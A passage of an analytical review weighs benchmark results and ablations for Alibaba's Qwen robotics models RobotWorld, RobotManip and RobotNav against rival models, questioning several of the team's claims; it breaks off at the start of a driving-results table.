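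On PBench, an Nvidia benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL answers questions about each clip and other software rates the picture. Of the 11 models tested, RobotWorld ranks third on the questions and seventh on picture quality, with the lowest aesthetic score. The team attributes the weaker picture quality to RobotWorld's lower resolution and says this resolution is enough for controlling robots, but doesn't test that. The team's claim that RobotWorld beats every open-source model on PBench depends on a lead of 0.002 over Cosmos.

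The team also claims strong results on RoboTwin-IF, a new benchmark of complex simulated tasks, but provides only example clips and no scores. It calls the test zero-shot, although RobotWorld's training data includes a small amount of material from the same simulator.

The benchmarks score models by different criteria. Wan 2.6 comes first on WorldModelBench but second to last on EWMBench. RobotWorld does well on both, which is better evidence that it generates good robot video in general than first place on just one would be.

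### From a good video to a working robot

Suppose RobotWorld generates a clip in which the gripper follows the right path but closes just beside the mug's handle, and the mug rises anyway. EWMBench would give the clip a perfect score for the path, because it tracks only the gripper. But a robot that copied the movement would fail to pick up the mug.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dream.exe*, looked for this kind of failure by converting generated videos into movements and running them on a simulated robot. They tested eight models on 101 tasks, along with a few variants. The best model, ByteDance's SeedDance 2.0, succeeded 16.5% of the time. Many failures involved phantom grasps or impossible arm movements. Some failures came from the conversion, since even videos of successful demonstrations led to success only 60.4% of the time.

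Zhao and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.03) between success and two AI judges' ratings of the videos' physical plausibility. They conclude that visual quality is a poor guide to whether a robot can carry out the movement. However, that figure depends heavily on one model, LTX 2.3, which had the highest plausibility rating but the lowest success rate. Without it, the correlation calculated from the published averages is about 0.54.

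Human judges rated LTX 2.3's videos least plausible, and across all the models and variants their ratings correlated with success at about 0.64. The study is therefore stronger evidence against using AI to judge physics than against having people judge videos by eye.

Ma and colleagues found a similar weakness. They had people score whether a world model predicted the right outcome for a policy, with some credit for realistic video. A general VLM's ratings of contact and force correlated slightly negatively with these scores (−0.11), while its ratings of whether the video followed the instruction correlated strongly and positively (0.84). Some measures of background stability were misleading because a completely still video scores well on them. EWMBench's measure of scene stability has the same weakness, but its path measures would penalise a still video.

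Smooth motion isn't a reliable sign of success either. *MiraBench* (2026) had people rate 210 videos from another robot world model. They rated the motion good or excellent in 60.4% of the videos, but rated only 20.9% of the videos good or excellent overall. In some, the arm moved smoothly but never approached its target.

Some evidence suggests that video scores predict usefulness. Jang and colleagues found that models with higher scores on DreamGen Bench also produced better training data for robots. RobotWorld leads that benchmark, which supports the first of its proposed uses. In tests by Shang and colleagues, a combined video score had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with value as training data and 0.360 with success at planning. The last two figures come from only six models, so they are very uncertain.

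Models that take exact movements as input tend to follow a path more accurately. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), two of them scored more than three times as high on path accuracy as the general video models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, although the general models made better-looking video. But several of the world models in the study had almost no success on a physical robot. RobotWorld takes a sentence instead of exact movements and still does well on path accuracy, at least when the task is familiar enough for the sentence to suggest the usual path.

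*Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena and Wanaskar, 2026) catalogued 160 benchmarks, of which only four turned a prediction into an action that a robot carried out. Alibaba could run such a test by fine-tuning RobotManip with and without clips from RobotWorld and comparing the results on its ALOHA robot. So far, the movement data Alibaba lists for RobotManip includes no RobotWorld video.

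## Experiments that change one part of the system

Training RobotManip with and without RobotWorld's clips would be an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component and keeps everything else the same. Ablations are the best evidence for why a model works. RobotManip and π0.5 differ in their VLMs, their training data and how they represent movement, so any of these could be the reason if RobotManip picks up a mug more often. If two versions of RobotManip differ only in how they represent movement, any difference in their success rates must come from that or from chance.

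The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* describes ablations run "at reduced pretraining scale". The setup varies between groups of experiments, so scores from different groups aren't comparable. For example, a version without camera-frame movements scores 54.2% in one group, while the full design scores 50.2% on the same test in another. The report includes no repeated training runs or error bars, so a difference of a point or two may be due to chance.

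Most of the ablations use RoboTwin-Clean2Rand, a simulated test with a two-armed robot. The team fine-tunes each version on demonstrations with a white background, default lighting and no clutter. The easy test setting keeps those conditions, and the hard one varies the background, lighting, clutter and table height at once.

### More data, with and without aligned actions

The team's main argument is that more data helps only if the numbers from different robots match. To test this, it pretrained three versions of RobotManip:

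- The unaligned version lists each robot's numbers in their original order and fills the rest of the 80 slots with zeros.
- The slots-only version gives each kind of number a fixed slot, but measures movement relative to the gripper's initial pose.
- The full design uses the same slots and measures movement along the camera's axes.

The team trained each version on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the pretraining mixture. Each subset contains all the smaller ones. The team then measured the squared error of the predicted movements on 154 tasks that weren't in any training set, across 15 embodiments.

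In both versions with fixed slots, the error fell roughly log-linearly, so going from 1% to 10% of the data reduced it by about as much as going from 10% to 100%. If the trend continued, another reduction of that size would take ten times the full mixture. In the unaligned version, the error for end-effector movements was much higher and changed erratically as the data grew.

This is good evidence that alignment helps a model learn from many robots. But the slots-only version also improved steadily, so the camera-frame movements weren't necessary for steady improvement, though they reduced the average end-effector error further.

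A robot can predict movements well on average and still miss the object it is reaching for, so the team also fine-tuned each version and measured its success rate. On the hard setting, the full design improved steadily with more pretraining data, reaching 50.2% with joint control and 56.6% with end-effector control. The other two versions scored lower and improved less consistently. On the easy setting, none of the three clearly improved with more pretraining data, which supports the team's view that tests close to the fine-tuning data are a poor way to measure the effect of pretraining.

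Camera-frame movements greatly improved end-effector control. The slots-only version scored 49.0% on the easy setting and 33.0% on the hard one, compared with 72.5% and 56.6% for the full design. The full design was the only version that did better with end-effector control than with joint control. However, the finished model scores slightly lower on the hard setting with end-effector control (60.8%) than with joint control (62.6%).

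The benefit of camera-frame movements is clearer on new robots. On three simulated robots that were not in its fine-tuning data, the finished model averaged 23.9% with end-effector control and 14.5% with joint control.

### Transferring skills to an ARX robot

The team also compared the three versions in the physical ARX trial described earlier, where the robot attempts four tasks that its 130 ARX demonstrations don't cover. The model had to draw on related skills from about 6,000 ALOHA demonstrations. Each version had ten attempts at each task:

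| Task | Unaligned | Slots only | Full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two plates | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Stack blocks | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Put fruit on the pink plate | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Put paper balls in a bucket | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Total out of 40 | 3 (7.5%) | 5 (12.5%) | 22 (55.0%) |

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 40 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 69% for the full design and from 5% to 26% for the slots-only version. The difference between the two reduced versions is only two attempts, which means little.

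This is the best evidence for camera-frame movements, because it comes from a controlled comparison on a physical robot. It also shows that lower prediction error does not guarantee success at a task. The slots-only version's predictions improved steadily with more data in the scaling experiment, but on the ARX it failed every attempt at three of the four tasks.

The team didn't test a version with aligned actions but no robot pretraining. The robot may have learned much of what it needed from the 6,000 ALOHA demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the 38,100-hour corpus contributed. The team also doesn't say whether the people running the trials knew which version was controlling the robot.

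### Execution history needs more flow-matching steps

RobotManip-Context, the version that receives a record of the robot's recent actions, did better only when the team also increased the number of flow-matching steps, which it calls denoising steps. These results come from an early checkpoint trained on less data, using joint control:

| Version | Steps | Easy | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
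| No history | 4 | 73.4% | 58.3% | 65.9% |
| With history | 4 | 72.1% | 54.4% | 63.3% |
| With history | 10 | 80.1% | 61.6% | 70.9% |
| With history | 20 | 79.8% | 62.1% | 71.0% |

Adding history lowered the average by 2.6 points with four steps and raised it by 5.0 points with ten. Using 20 steps added almost nothing more.

The table has no result for ten steps without history, so the 5.0-point gain could come partly from the extra steps. The team says four steps already produced smooth movement without history, but smooth movement doesn't necessarily mean a higher success rate. In the earlier vase example, which used no history, ten steps gave a cleaner choice between left and right.

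The team also interprets the result as evidence that the model uses history to identify which robot it is controlling. This test can't establish that, because it uses the same type of robot throughout. A better test would give the model a history from a different robot and check whether its performance fell. LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that varies one condition at a time, provides some indirect support. When the robot started in an unfamiliar position, the finished model scored 83.9% with history and 75.5% without it.

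In the finished models, history raised the hard-setting score from 62.6% to 69.4% but lowered the success rate on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, from 35.9% to 33.8%.

In the same group of experiments, the team tested ways of specifying the robot in the prompt, without history or camera-frame movements. A structured form raised the average from 62.7% to 65.9%, a description in ordinary language raised it to 63.4%, and a learned tag for each robot lowered it to 61.2%.

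### How much the synthetic video helps

To measure the value of human video, the team compared three pretraining mixtures. One contained only robot data. In the other two, 30% of the mixture was human video, either in its original form or converted to show robot arms. The number of training steps and the fine-tuning data were the same for all three:

| Pretraining data | Easy | Hard | LIBERO-Plus |
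|---|---|---|---|
| Robot data only | 72.9% | 54.7% | 87.1% |
| With original human video | 73.4% | 55.0% | 88.4% |
| With converted video | 74.2% | 58.7% | 89.0% |

The converted video raised the hard-setting score by 4.0 points, a modest gain for a source that makes up 65% of the corpus. The original video added only 0.3 points, so nearly all of the gain depended on the conversion. On LIBERO-Plus, the original video accounted for 1.3 points of the 1.9-point gain. The largest improvement there was with unfamiliar camera positions, from 72.8% to 80.0%, which makes sense because head-mounted cameras record the same kind of task from many angles.

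The experiment shows that converted video helps, but not that the team needed 24,808 hours of it. Testing that would require varying the amount of converted video while keeping the robot data fixed, whereas the scaling experiment shrinks the whole mixture at once. Alibaba's description of synthetic data as the "primary scaling engine" is accurate in terms of hours, but the team hasn't tested whether it explains the model's performance.

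### The effect of image-and-text data

Removing the image-and-text data from pretraining did more damage:

| Test | With image-and-text data | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 99.1% | 98.2% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 90.1% | 88.9% |
| Clean2Rand, easy | 73.2% | 66.5% |
| Clean2Rand, hard | 62.6% | 54.4% |
| RoboTwin-IF | 71.6% | 64.6% |

RoboTwin-IF tests whether the robot follows the instruction when a scene allows several actions, such as ringing a bell or pressing a stapler. A drop there would be expected if the model had lost some of its ability to understand language. But the largest drop was on the hard setting of Clean2Rand, which changes the scene rather than the instructions, so the data must also help the model cope with unfamiliar scenes.

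Removing all 28 million image-and-text samples caused an 8.2-point drop, about twice the gain from converted video, although these samples make up only a tenth of the training mixture. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different setups. The drop still matters to anyone trying to reproduce RobotManip, since Alibaba's image-and-text mixture includes proprietary data. Because the team removed all the samples at once, the experiment can't show whether the general pictures, the spatial questions or the robot-specific exercises were responsible.

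Keeping image-and-text data during fine-tuning had a smaller effect. It raised the RoboTwin-IF score from 71.6% to 73.1% and barely changed the score in the hard setting. On LIBERO-Plus, however, success with altered instructions rose from 86.9% to 93.9%. Keeping this data therefore looks most useful when people will phrase requests in many different ways.

### The "exclusive prerequisite" claim

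When the team fine-tuned RobotManip only on RoboTwin data, the score on RoboTwin-IF rose at first and then fell as training continued. Making image-and-text data 10% of the mixture reduced the decline. The team eliminated it by keeping that data and also making demonstrations from other simulators and physical robots 75% of the movement data.

The team then repeated this mixed post-training without camera-frame movements. The RoboTwin-IF scores were:

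| Version | RoboTwin data only | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| Without camera-frame movements | 35.0% | 0.0% |
| Full design | 71.6% | 75.8% |

The team concludes from this that its camera-frame design is the "exclusive prerequisite" for mixed post-training, and that without it the model is "entirely incapable" of learning from mixed data. The results show that the full design benefited from this mixture and that one alternative failed completely, but not that every other design would fail. The team could have tried measuring movements from the robot's base or using a different proportion of mixed data.

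The scaling experiment also contradicts the stronger form of the claim. In that experiment, the slots-only version learned from a mixture of data from many robots, and its error fell steadily as the mixture grew. It evidently learned something from mixed data, so the score of zero needs a more specific explanation.

The other demonstrations may have taught the model movements that were wrong for the RoboTwin robot. The team converted these demonstrations to end-effector movements, the kind of control at which the slots-only version was weakest. A test with joint control, or with only the image-and-text data added, would help locate the problem. A mistake in the setup can also cause a complete failure, and the team doesn't describe any checks for one.

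### RobotManip's other design choices

Three ways of connecting the Qwen model to the action expert scored 86.4%, 87.0% and 87.5% on LIBERO-Plus. The team chose the third, which also needed the least computation. The scores are so close that the lower computation is a better reason for the choice than the higher score.

The team's other explanations have less support. The team attributes RobotManip's success at two-armed tasks on physical robots partly to the converted human video, but compared models trained with and without that video only in simulation. It also suggests that RobotManip learned to retry failed grasps from demonstrations that include mistakes and corrections, but didn't test this. The team also gives no scores for training without the data filters or without the random choice of history.

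### Larger RobotNav models aren't always better

The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* claims "favourable scaling from 2B to 8B parameters", but its results tables include only the 4B and 8B models. These are some of their scores:

| Task | Benchmark | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a route, four cameras | R2R | 69.5% | 72.1% |
| Following a route, four cameras | RxR | 75.2% | 76.5% |
| Following a route, one camera | R2R | 66.9% | 65.7% |
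| Following a route, one camera | RxR | 71.3% | 73.4% |
| Searching for an object | MP3D | 52.2% | 48.8% |
| Searching for an object | HM3D | 75.6% | 71.2% |
| Following a person | EVT-Bench | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| Driving | NAVSIM score | 91.4 | 90.9 |

The larger model is usually better at following routes, but the smaller 4B model has a higher success rate in object search, on both benchmarks in the table and on all three parts of another, HM3D-OVON. The larger model scores higher in those searches on a measure that combines success with path length, so it seems to take more direct routes when it succeeds. The 4B model may be the better choice for finding objects, and it needs less computing.

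The team also trained RobotNav on different fractions of its navigation data, from 12.5% to 100%. More data helped most with driving and following routes, especially the long routes in RxR. Performance at following people levelled off early and then fluctuated. This suggests that the large corpus is useful for some tasks, but the experiment can't show which kinds of data helped because it varied only the total amount.

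### What RobotNav needs to see

The clearest ablations for RobotNav change its input. Using four cameras instead of one raised the 8B model's success from 65.7% to 72.1% on R2R and from 73.4% to 76.5% on RxR. In the NAVSIM driving test, giving the model the car's path over the previous three frames raised the score from 79.5 to 91.4 for the 4B model and 90.9 for the 8B model. Driving scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the model had this information.

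The team tested the memory settings with the 4B model on 500 R2R routes. Increasing the budget from 2,048 to 4,608 tokens raised success from 70.8% to 74.6%. With a budget of 3,584 tokens, the robot came close enough to the goal at some point on the largest share of routes. When the team varied γ, the preference for recent pictures, success peaked at 72.5% with γ = 3.

The 4,608-token budget is slightly outside the range used in training, so this result supports the claim that RobotNav can handle moderately unfamiliar settings. But the team ran these tests only on route-following. RobotNav is designed on the assumption that searching for a mug and following a person need different settings, but the team didn't test either task with more than one configuration. The team also didn't compare a planner that changes the settings during an errand with one that leaves them fixed, or training with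 random settings with training with constant ones.

The team also says that learning several navigation tasks together gives RobotNav spatial skills that transfer between tasks, but it reports no comparison with models trained on one task each. It suggests that joint training may also explain RobotNav's lower success at following people, but this explanation is untested too.

The team also gives no scores for RobotNav trained without images and text. RobotManip's ablation makes it plausible that they help, but RobotManip has a different task and data mixture. The team gives no scores comparing camera names with angles either.

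The team ran one controlled test of the complete navigation system, in which a robot explores a building to answer questions. Replacing the planner Qwen3.5-Plus with Qwen3.6-Plus, while keeping the same 8B RobotNav, raised accuracy on the HM-EQA benchmark from 74.1% to 76.7%. The team didn't test a different navigation model with the same planner, so RobotNav's own contribution to the system's accuracy is unknown.

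## Tests in simulation

Most of Alibaba's scores for RobotManip and RobotNav come from simulated tests, which can run thousands of attempts without wearing out a robot. The Qwen team argues in the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* that a high score on a popular test may reveal little about how a model handles anything new, and the team's own results mostly support this.

### High scores without robot pretraining

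LIBERO tests a single arm on tabletop tasks, and RoboTwin has 50 tasks for two arms. On both, models that learn robot control only from the benchmark's own demonstrations do as well as the pretrained π0.5:

| Model | Large-scale robot pretraining | LIBERO | RoboTwin, easy | RoboTwin, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Yes | 97.6% | 82.7% | 76.8% |
| StarVLA | No | 98.0% | 85.7% | 87.3% |
| RobotManip without it | No | 98.2% | 88.7% | 88.4% |
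| RobotManip | Yes | 99.1% | 93.4% | 92.5% |

LIBERO has little room left for improvement. According to *WAMotor* (2026), the usual test has 40 tasks with 50 attempts at each. At that size, the scores of RobotManip (99.1%) and RobotManip-Context (99.2%), the version with execution history, differ by two attempts out of 2,000. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) provides outside evidence of the same problem, with six open models all averaging between 96.5% and 98.1%.

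The team's most striking example is StarVLA, an open-source model. It scores 85.7% on RoboTwin's easy setting but 10.6% on the hard setting of RoboTwin-Clean2Rand, where the model trains only on plain scenes and is then tested on varied ones. However, the two figures differ in training data as well as test scenes. Developers often train on both kinds of scene for the standard RoboTwin test. *LiLa-WAM* (2026), for example, used 50 plain and 500 varied demonstrations per task, and *RynnVLA-Latent* (2026) also used both kinds.

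With that narrower training, StarVLA scores 58.1% on the easy setting, so about 28 points of the 75-point fall appear before the test scenes change. The varied scenes account for the other 47 or so, which is still a severe drop, since StarVLA loses more than four-fifths of its successes.

A fairer comparison is between RobotManip and the version that skipped robot pretraining. On Clean2Rand's easy setting they are almost equal, at 73.2% and 71.6%. On the hard setting, RobotManip scores 62.6% and the other version 22.6%. Clutter causes most of the drop, since adding distracting objects alone lowers the score of the version without pretraining to 24.6%, whereas a change of lighting leaves it at 70.7%.

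Pretraining doesn't guarantee this kind of robustness, though. Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7 is pretrained, but it scores 20.7% on the same hard setting, slightly below the RobotManip version without pretraining. Similarly, the pretrained π0 scores 53.6% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 74.1% for StarVLA. These tests can show that RobotManip's pretraining works, but they don't separate pretrained models from others as clearly as the team suggests.

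### Manipulation under changed conditions

The team therefore puts more weight on six tests in which something changes between training and testing:

| Test | What changes | RobotManip | RobotManip-Context | π0.5 | Best other rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | One of seven conditions, such as the camera position | 89.0% | 91.4% | 84.4% | Being-H0.7, 84.8% |
| Clean2Rand, hard | Background, lighting, clutter and table height together | 62.6% | 69.4% | 47.9% | Abot-M0, 36.0% |
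| RoboCasa365 | Kitchen layouts and objects, and some whole tasks | 35.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% | RLDX-1, 33.2% |
| EBench | Background, instruction, objects, or all three | 45.6% | 43.6% | 27.1% | InternVLA-A1, 23.9% |
| RoboTwin-IF | Wording, in scenes that allow several actions | 72.2% | 72.0% | 49.6% | StarVLA, 29.4% |
| RoboTwin-XE | The robot, along with the scene | 23.9% | Not reported | 9.2% | None tested |

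Alibaba's headline figures come from two versions of RobotManip. The LIBERO-Plus and Clean2Rand scores are from RobotManip-Context, and the rest are from the version without history. In each case, the figure is the higher of the two versions' scores. Both versions beat π0.5 wherever the team tested them, so mixing them doesn't change the ranking, but it widens some of the margins. On Clean2Rand's hard setting, the lead over π0.5 is 21.5 points with history and 14.7 without.

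Very small differences in these scores mean little. The team reports that the version without history scored 89.0% on LIBERO-Plus in the main results but 90.1% in an ablation, and its two figures for RoboTwin-IF are 72.2% and 71.6%. RobotManip-Context's 0.6-point lead over RLDX-1 on RoboCasa365 could easily disappear in a second run.

#### LIBERO-Plus and Clean2Rand

LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 altered versions of LIBERO's tasks. The models train on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and are then tested with an unfamiliar camera position, starting pose, wording, lighting, background, object layout or level of sensor noise.

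Most recent models already cope well with new lighting and backgrounds, but they differ more under other changes. When the camera is moved, RobotManip-Context succeeds 89.9% of the time, compared with 78.4% for π0.5 and 82.0% for Being-H0.7. When the arm starts in an unfamiliar pose, RobotManip-Context scores 83.9%, ten points more than π0.5. When the wording changes, it scores 86.5%, slightly below StarVLA's 88.5%. The RobotManip version without robot pretraining scores 88.1% on that test, so learning to control robots may have slightly weakened the model's language skills.

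On Clean2Rand's plain scenes, RobotManip without history scores about the same as π0.5 (73.2% versus 73.1%). It outperforms π0.5 only when the scene changes. It scores higher with random backgrounds (74.6%) than with the plain white one it trained on. The team thinks this is because most of the pretraining data shows real rooms, which look more like the random backgrounds. A 1.4-point difference is weak support for that explanation, but it suggests that new backgrounds do little to lower the model's score.

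#### RoboCasa365 and EBench

RoboCasa365 takes place in simulated kitchens. It has 18 basic skills and two groups of longer tasks, one that appears in training and one that doesn't:

| Model | Basic skills | Longer tasks from training | New longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 39.6% | 7.1% | 1.2% |
| RLDX-1 | 63.0% | 27.5% | 5.4% |
| RobotManip | 68.6% | 20.1% | 14.9% |
| RobotManip-Context | 63.9% | 22.6% | 11.2% |

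RobotManip leads RLDX-1 by only 2.7 points overall. RLDX-1 is better at longer tasks it has practised. RobotManip succeeds almost three times as often at new tasks, though it still fails at them about six times out of seven. The result on new tasks is more useful to someone who wants a robot to do something its developers didn't anticipate.

EBench uses a simulated robot with two arms on a moving base and has 794 test cases across 26 types of task. RobotManip's biggest lead over π0.5 is on tabletop work that requires dexterity, where it scores 50.0% against 12.9%. The lead is much smaller on simple picking and placing, where RobotManip scores 56.5%, π0.5 scores 45.0%, and another model, X-VLA, scores 50.0%.

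π0.5 scores 34.6% when only the background changes and 23.3% when the background, instruction and objects all change. RobotManip scores 45.3% and 46.8% in the same two conditions. The small rise is probably chance, since the extra changes can't have helped, but the absence of any drop is impressive. RobotManip still fails more than half the time, so its remaining problems must be mostly with the tasks themselves rather than with the changes.

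### One scene, two instructions

Alibaba designed RoboTwin-IF to detect models that repeat behavior they learned in training instead of following the instruction. The models train only on RoboTwin's plain scenes, and the test uses instruction wordings that the team kept out of training.

In one group of scenes, a stapler and a coloured pad lie on a table with one or two other objects. The instruction is either to press the stapler or to move it onto the pad. The pad is there in both cases, so the robot can't tell from the picture alone which task to do. A robot that always pressed the stapler would succeed about half the time if the two instructions were equally common. StarVLA's score of 49% is consistent with that behaviour, though failed movements could produce the same figure. π0.5 scores 92% and RobotManip 90%, so both evidently use the instruction.

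RobotManip's advantage comes from the other four groups of scenes:

| What the robot has to do | StarVLA | π0.5 | RobotManip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the named object out of four | 11% | 44% | 79% |
| Put one object beside or on top of another | 13% | 20% | 57% |
| Open a drawer and put a microphone inside | 0% | 15% | 42% |
| Press or move a stapler | 49% | 92% | 90% |
| Ring a bell, press a stapler or pick up an object | 74% | 66% | 93% |

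The scores depend on both understanding and physical skill. A robot that reaches for the right object but drops it gets no credit, and the drawer task would be difficult even for a robot that understood the sentence perfectly. The team doesn't report how often each robot approached the correct object, which would help separate understanding from skill. But in the first group, choosing at random among four objects would succeed at most 25% of the time, so RobotManip must be connecting the words with what the cameras show to score 79%.

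### The threefold lead in moving to new robots

RoboTwin-XE, Alibaba's other new test, is the source of its claim that RobotManip is about three times as good at transferring skills between robots. The team trains a model on plain scenes with an ALOHA robot, then replaces its arms with arms from ARX, UR5 or Franka robots and applies all the hard setting's changes as well. Each model can control either the joints or the end effector:

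| Model and control mode | ARX | UR5 | Franka | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, joints | 24.6% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 9.2% |
| π0.5, end effector | 11.5% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 7.5% |
| RobotManip, joints | 37.6% | 4.1% | 1.8% | 14.5% |
| RobotManip, end effector | 42.9% | 22.8% | 5.9% | 23.9% |

Alibaba compares RobotManip's 23.9% with the 7.5% that π0.5 scores in its weaker control mode, which gives a 3.2-fold lead. π0.5 scores 9.2% in its better mode, which reduces the lead to 2.6-fold. If a user chose the better mode for each robot, π0.5's average would rise to 11.9% and the lead would fall to twofold.

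That is still a clear advantage, but RobotManip fails three times out of four. Its success depends heavily on how much the new arm resembles the old one. It succeeds 42.9% of the time with the ARX arm, which has six joints and a similar reach to the ALOHA's, but only 5.9% of the time with the Franka, which has seven joints and a longer reach.

The three robots the team calls unseen were absent only from the fine-tuning data. RobotManip's pretraining data includes all three arm families, and the DROID dataset alone contributes 500 hours of Franka demonstrations. The poor Franka result is more discouraging than it looks, because the model had already learned from many examples of that arm and still couldn't perform the newly trained tasks with it.

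The test also suits RobotManip's design. The team keeps the cameras in the same positions for every robot, and the simulator provides those positions exactly, so RobotManip's camera-frame movements aren't affected by the calibration errors of a physical setup. Alibaba ran π0.5 on both new tests itself, so results from another laboratory would make the comparison more convincing.

### Following written routes

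RobotNav's tests mostly measure whether a simulated robot arrives, and how directly. Majumdar, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robostral Navigate*, a report on a rival model from the French AI company Mistral, define the usual measures:

- **Success rate** is the share of attempts in which the robot stops within 3 m of the goal.
- **Oracle success** is the share in which it comes within 3 m at any point, even if it then carries on.
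- **SPL**, or success weighted by path length, gives less credit for a successful attempt the longer the detour.

For a single attempt,

SPL = S × shortest path / max(actual path, shortest path)

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The published score is the average over all attempts. If the fridge is 10 m away and the robot takes 12.5 m to reach it, the attempt earns 0.8. If the robot passes the fridge and stops in the next room, it counts towards oracle success but has an SPL of zero.

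VLN-CE, the main test of route-following, combines the R2R and RxR benchmarks mentioned earlier. It uses simulated copies of real buildings, and the scores below come from buildings that aren't in the training data:

| Model | Cameras | R2R success | R2R SPL | RxR success | RxR SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NavFoM | Several | 61.7% | 55.3 | 64.4% | 56.2 |
| ABot-N0 | Several | 66.4% | 63.9 | 69.3% | 60.0 |
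| OmniNav | Several | 69.5% | 66.1 | 73.6% | 62.0 |
| RobotNav 8B | Four | 72.1% | 66.6 | 76.5% | 65.7 |
| RobotNav 8B | One | 65.7% | 59.6 | 73.4% | 63.5 |
| Robostral Navigate | One | 77.4% | 74.2 | 75.1% | 68.7 |

The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* emphasises leads of 10.4 and 12.1 points over NavFoM. RobotNav's leads over OmniNav, the strongest rival in the report's table, are smaller, at 2.6 points on R2R and 2.9 on RxR. RobotNav's oracle success on R2R is 78.5%, so in about 6% of attempts the robot reached the right area but failed to stop there.

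In July 2026, Mistral's model beat RobotNav's R2R record, scoring 77.4% with one camera, 5.3 points more than RobotNav with four. On RxR, RobotNav with four cameras still has the higher success rate, though Mistral's model takes more direct routes and is ahead when both have one camera. The comparison isn't exact, because Majumdar and colleagues used only the English instructions in RxR and let the simulator's pathfinding software move the robot between waypoints, which can take it around obstacles the model hasn't accounted for.

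After learning from recorded routes, Mistral's model also practised in the simulator, which RobotNav did not do, and received a reward based on how close to the goal it finished. This raised its R2R score from 73.4% to 77.4%. Before that, it was only 1.3 points ahead of RobotNav with four cameras, so similar practice may improve RobotNav too.

Two other later models haven't beaten RobotNav's best RxR score. *ABot-N1* (2026), the successor to ABot-N0, scores 70.9% on R2R and 73.9% on RxR. Its developers attribute its lower RxR score to RobotNav's use of more RxR training data. In *See What I Need, Dream What I Want*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) claim a new R2R record of 71.1% for their model RepresentNav. But they compare it only with the 4B version of RobotNav, and Mistral's model and the four-camera 8B version of RobotNav both score higher.

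RepresentNav has a much bigger lead on VLNVerse, a newer test that simulates the physics of the robot's movement. With detailed instructions, RepresentNav scores 83.8%, compared with 63.8% for RobotNav and 51.6% for NavFoM. Chen and colleagues trained on half a million samples from VLNVerse, whereas Alibaba lists none among RobotNav's data. Training on similar scenes probably explains much of the 20-point gap, and the Qwen team itself objects to standard manipulation tests because they reward such training.

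RobotNav also does well on VLN-PE, where the simulated robot can fall over. It completes 65.5% of the routes, against 60.4% for a rival called InternVLA-N1. But RobotNav falls in about 4% of attempts, compared with less than 1% for InternVLA-N1.

### Finding objects and following people

On MP3D, where the robot has to find a given type of object, RobotNav 4B, the better size for this task, succeeds 52.2% of the time. CogNav, the best rival in Alibaba's table, succeeds 46.6% of the time, even though it also uses depth or movement sensors that RobotNav doesn't use.

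On HM3D, another set of buildings, RobotNav scores 75.6% and Uni-NaVid 73.7%, but the scores come from different versions of the test. The team tested RobotNav on a newer version with more buildings and revised object labels, which it describes as harder. If it is harder, RobotNav's real lead is larger than two points, but the table has no results for other models on that version. Uni-NaVid's routes were more direct, with an SPL of 37.1 against RobotNav's 30.6.

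HM3D-OVON allows a wider range of object names and divides them into those in its training set, synonyms of them, and new ones:

| Object names | RobotNav 4B success | ABot-N0 success | RobotNav 4B SPL | ABot-N0 SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From training | 57.7% | 55.3% | 24.4 | 32.1 |
| Synonyms | 60.1% | 55.4% | 25.1 | 33.2 |
| New | 53.1% | 54.0% | 20.9 | 30.5 |

RobotNav finds more of the familiar objects, while ABot-N0 is slightly ahead on new ones and takes much shorter routes throughout. Dividing SPL by the success rate roughly measures how direct the successful searches were. For new objects, this ratio is 0.39 for RobotNav and 0.56 for ABot-N0. If the nearest mug were 10 m away, they would travel about 25 m and 18 m respectively to reach it. ABot-N0 had cameras facing in several directions and RobotNav had only one, so RobotNav may have travelled some of the extra distance just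 to look around.

EVT-Bench asks the robot to follow a person through a crowded building. Its tracking rate measures how much of the time the robot follows properly, while its success rate depends on how the attempt ends. RobotNav is better on the first than the second:

| Model, one camera | Tracking rate | Success rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackVLA++ | 81.0% | 86.0% | 2.1% |
| ABot-N0 | 87.6% | 86.9% | 8.5% |
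| RobotNav 4B | 90.0% | 77.4% | 6.4% |
| RobotNav 8B | 89.7% | 78.6% | 5.7% |
| RepresentNav | 92.7% | 87.1% | 4.6% |

The Qwen team suggests that training on many tasks may explain RobotNav's low success rate, and describes ABot-N0 and TrackVLA++ as specialised for tracking. But ABot-N0 is a general navigation model. So is NavFoM, which scores 85.0%, so training on several tasks evidently doesn't rule out a high success rate. In October, RepresentNav passed RobotNav on all three measures, using the same VLM as RobotNav 4B and about a third as many training samples.

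### Driving

NAVSIM rates a car's planned path for safety, comfort and progress. RobotNav 4B scores 91.4 out of 100, just ahead of ReflectDrive at 91.1 and ReCogDrive at 90.8. Human drivers score 94.8. Without the car's recent path as input, RobotNav scores 79.5, below even NavFoM's 84.3. The team doesn't say which rivals had that information, so RobotNav's 0.3-point lead is little reason to prefer it.

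The test also resembles RobotNav's training data. NAVSIM takes its scenes from OpenScene, which supplied 3.14 million of RobotNav's 3.22 million driving samples. The test scenes are separate from the training scenes, but they show the same kinds of roads through the same kinds of cameras.

AlpaSim is a harder test of driving because the simulation continues from wherever the model takes the car. A small steering error changes the next picture and can lead to a larger one. The team ran RobotNav on its 920 scenarios without any training for them:

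| Model | Score | Close encounters at fault | Left the road |
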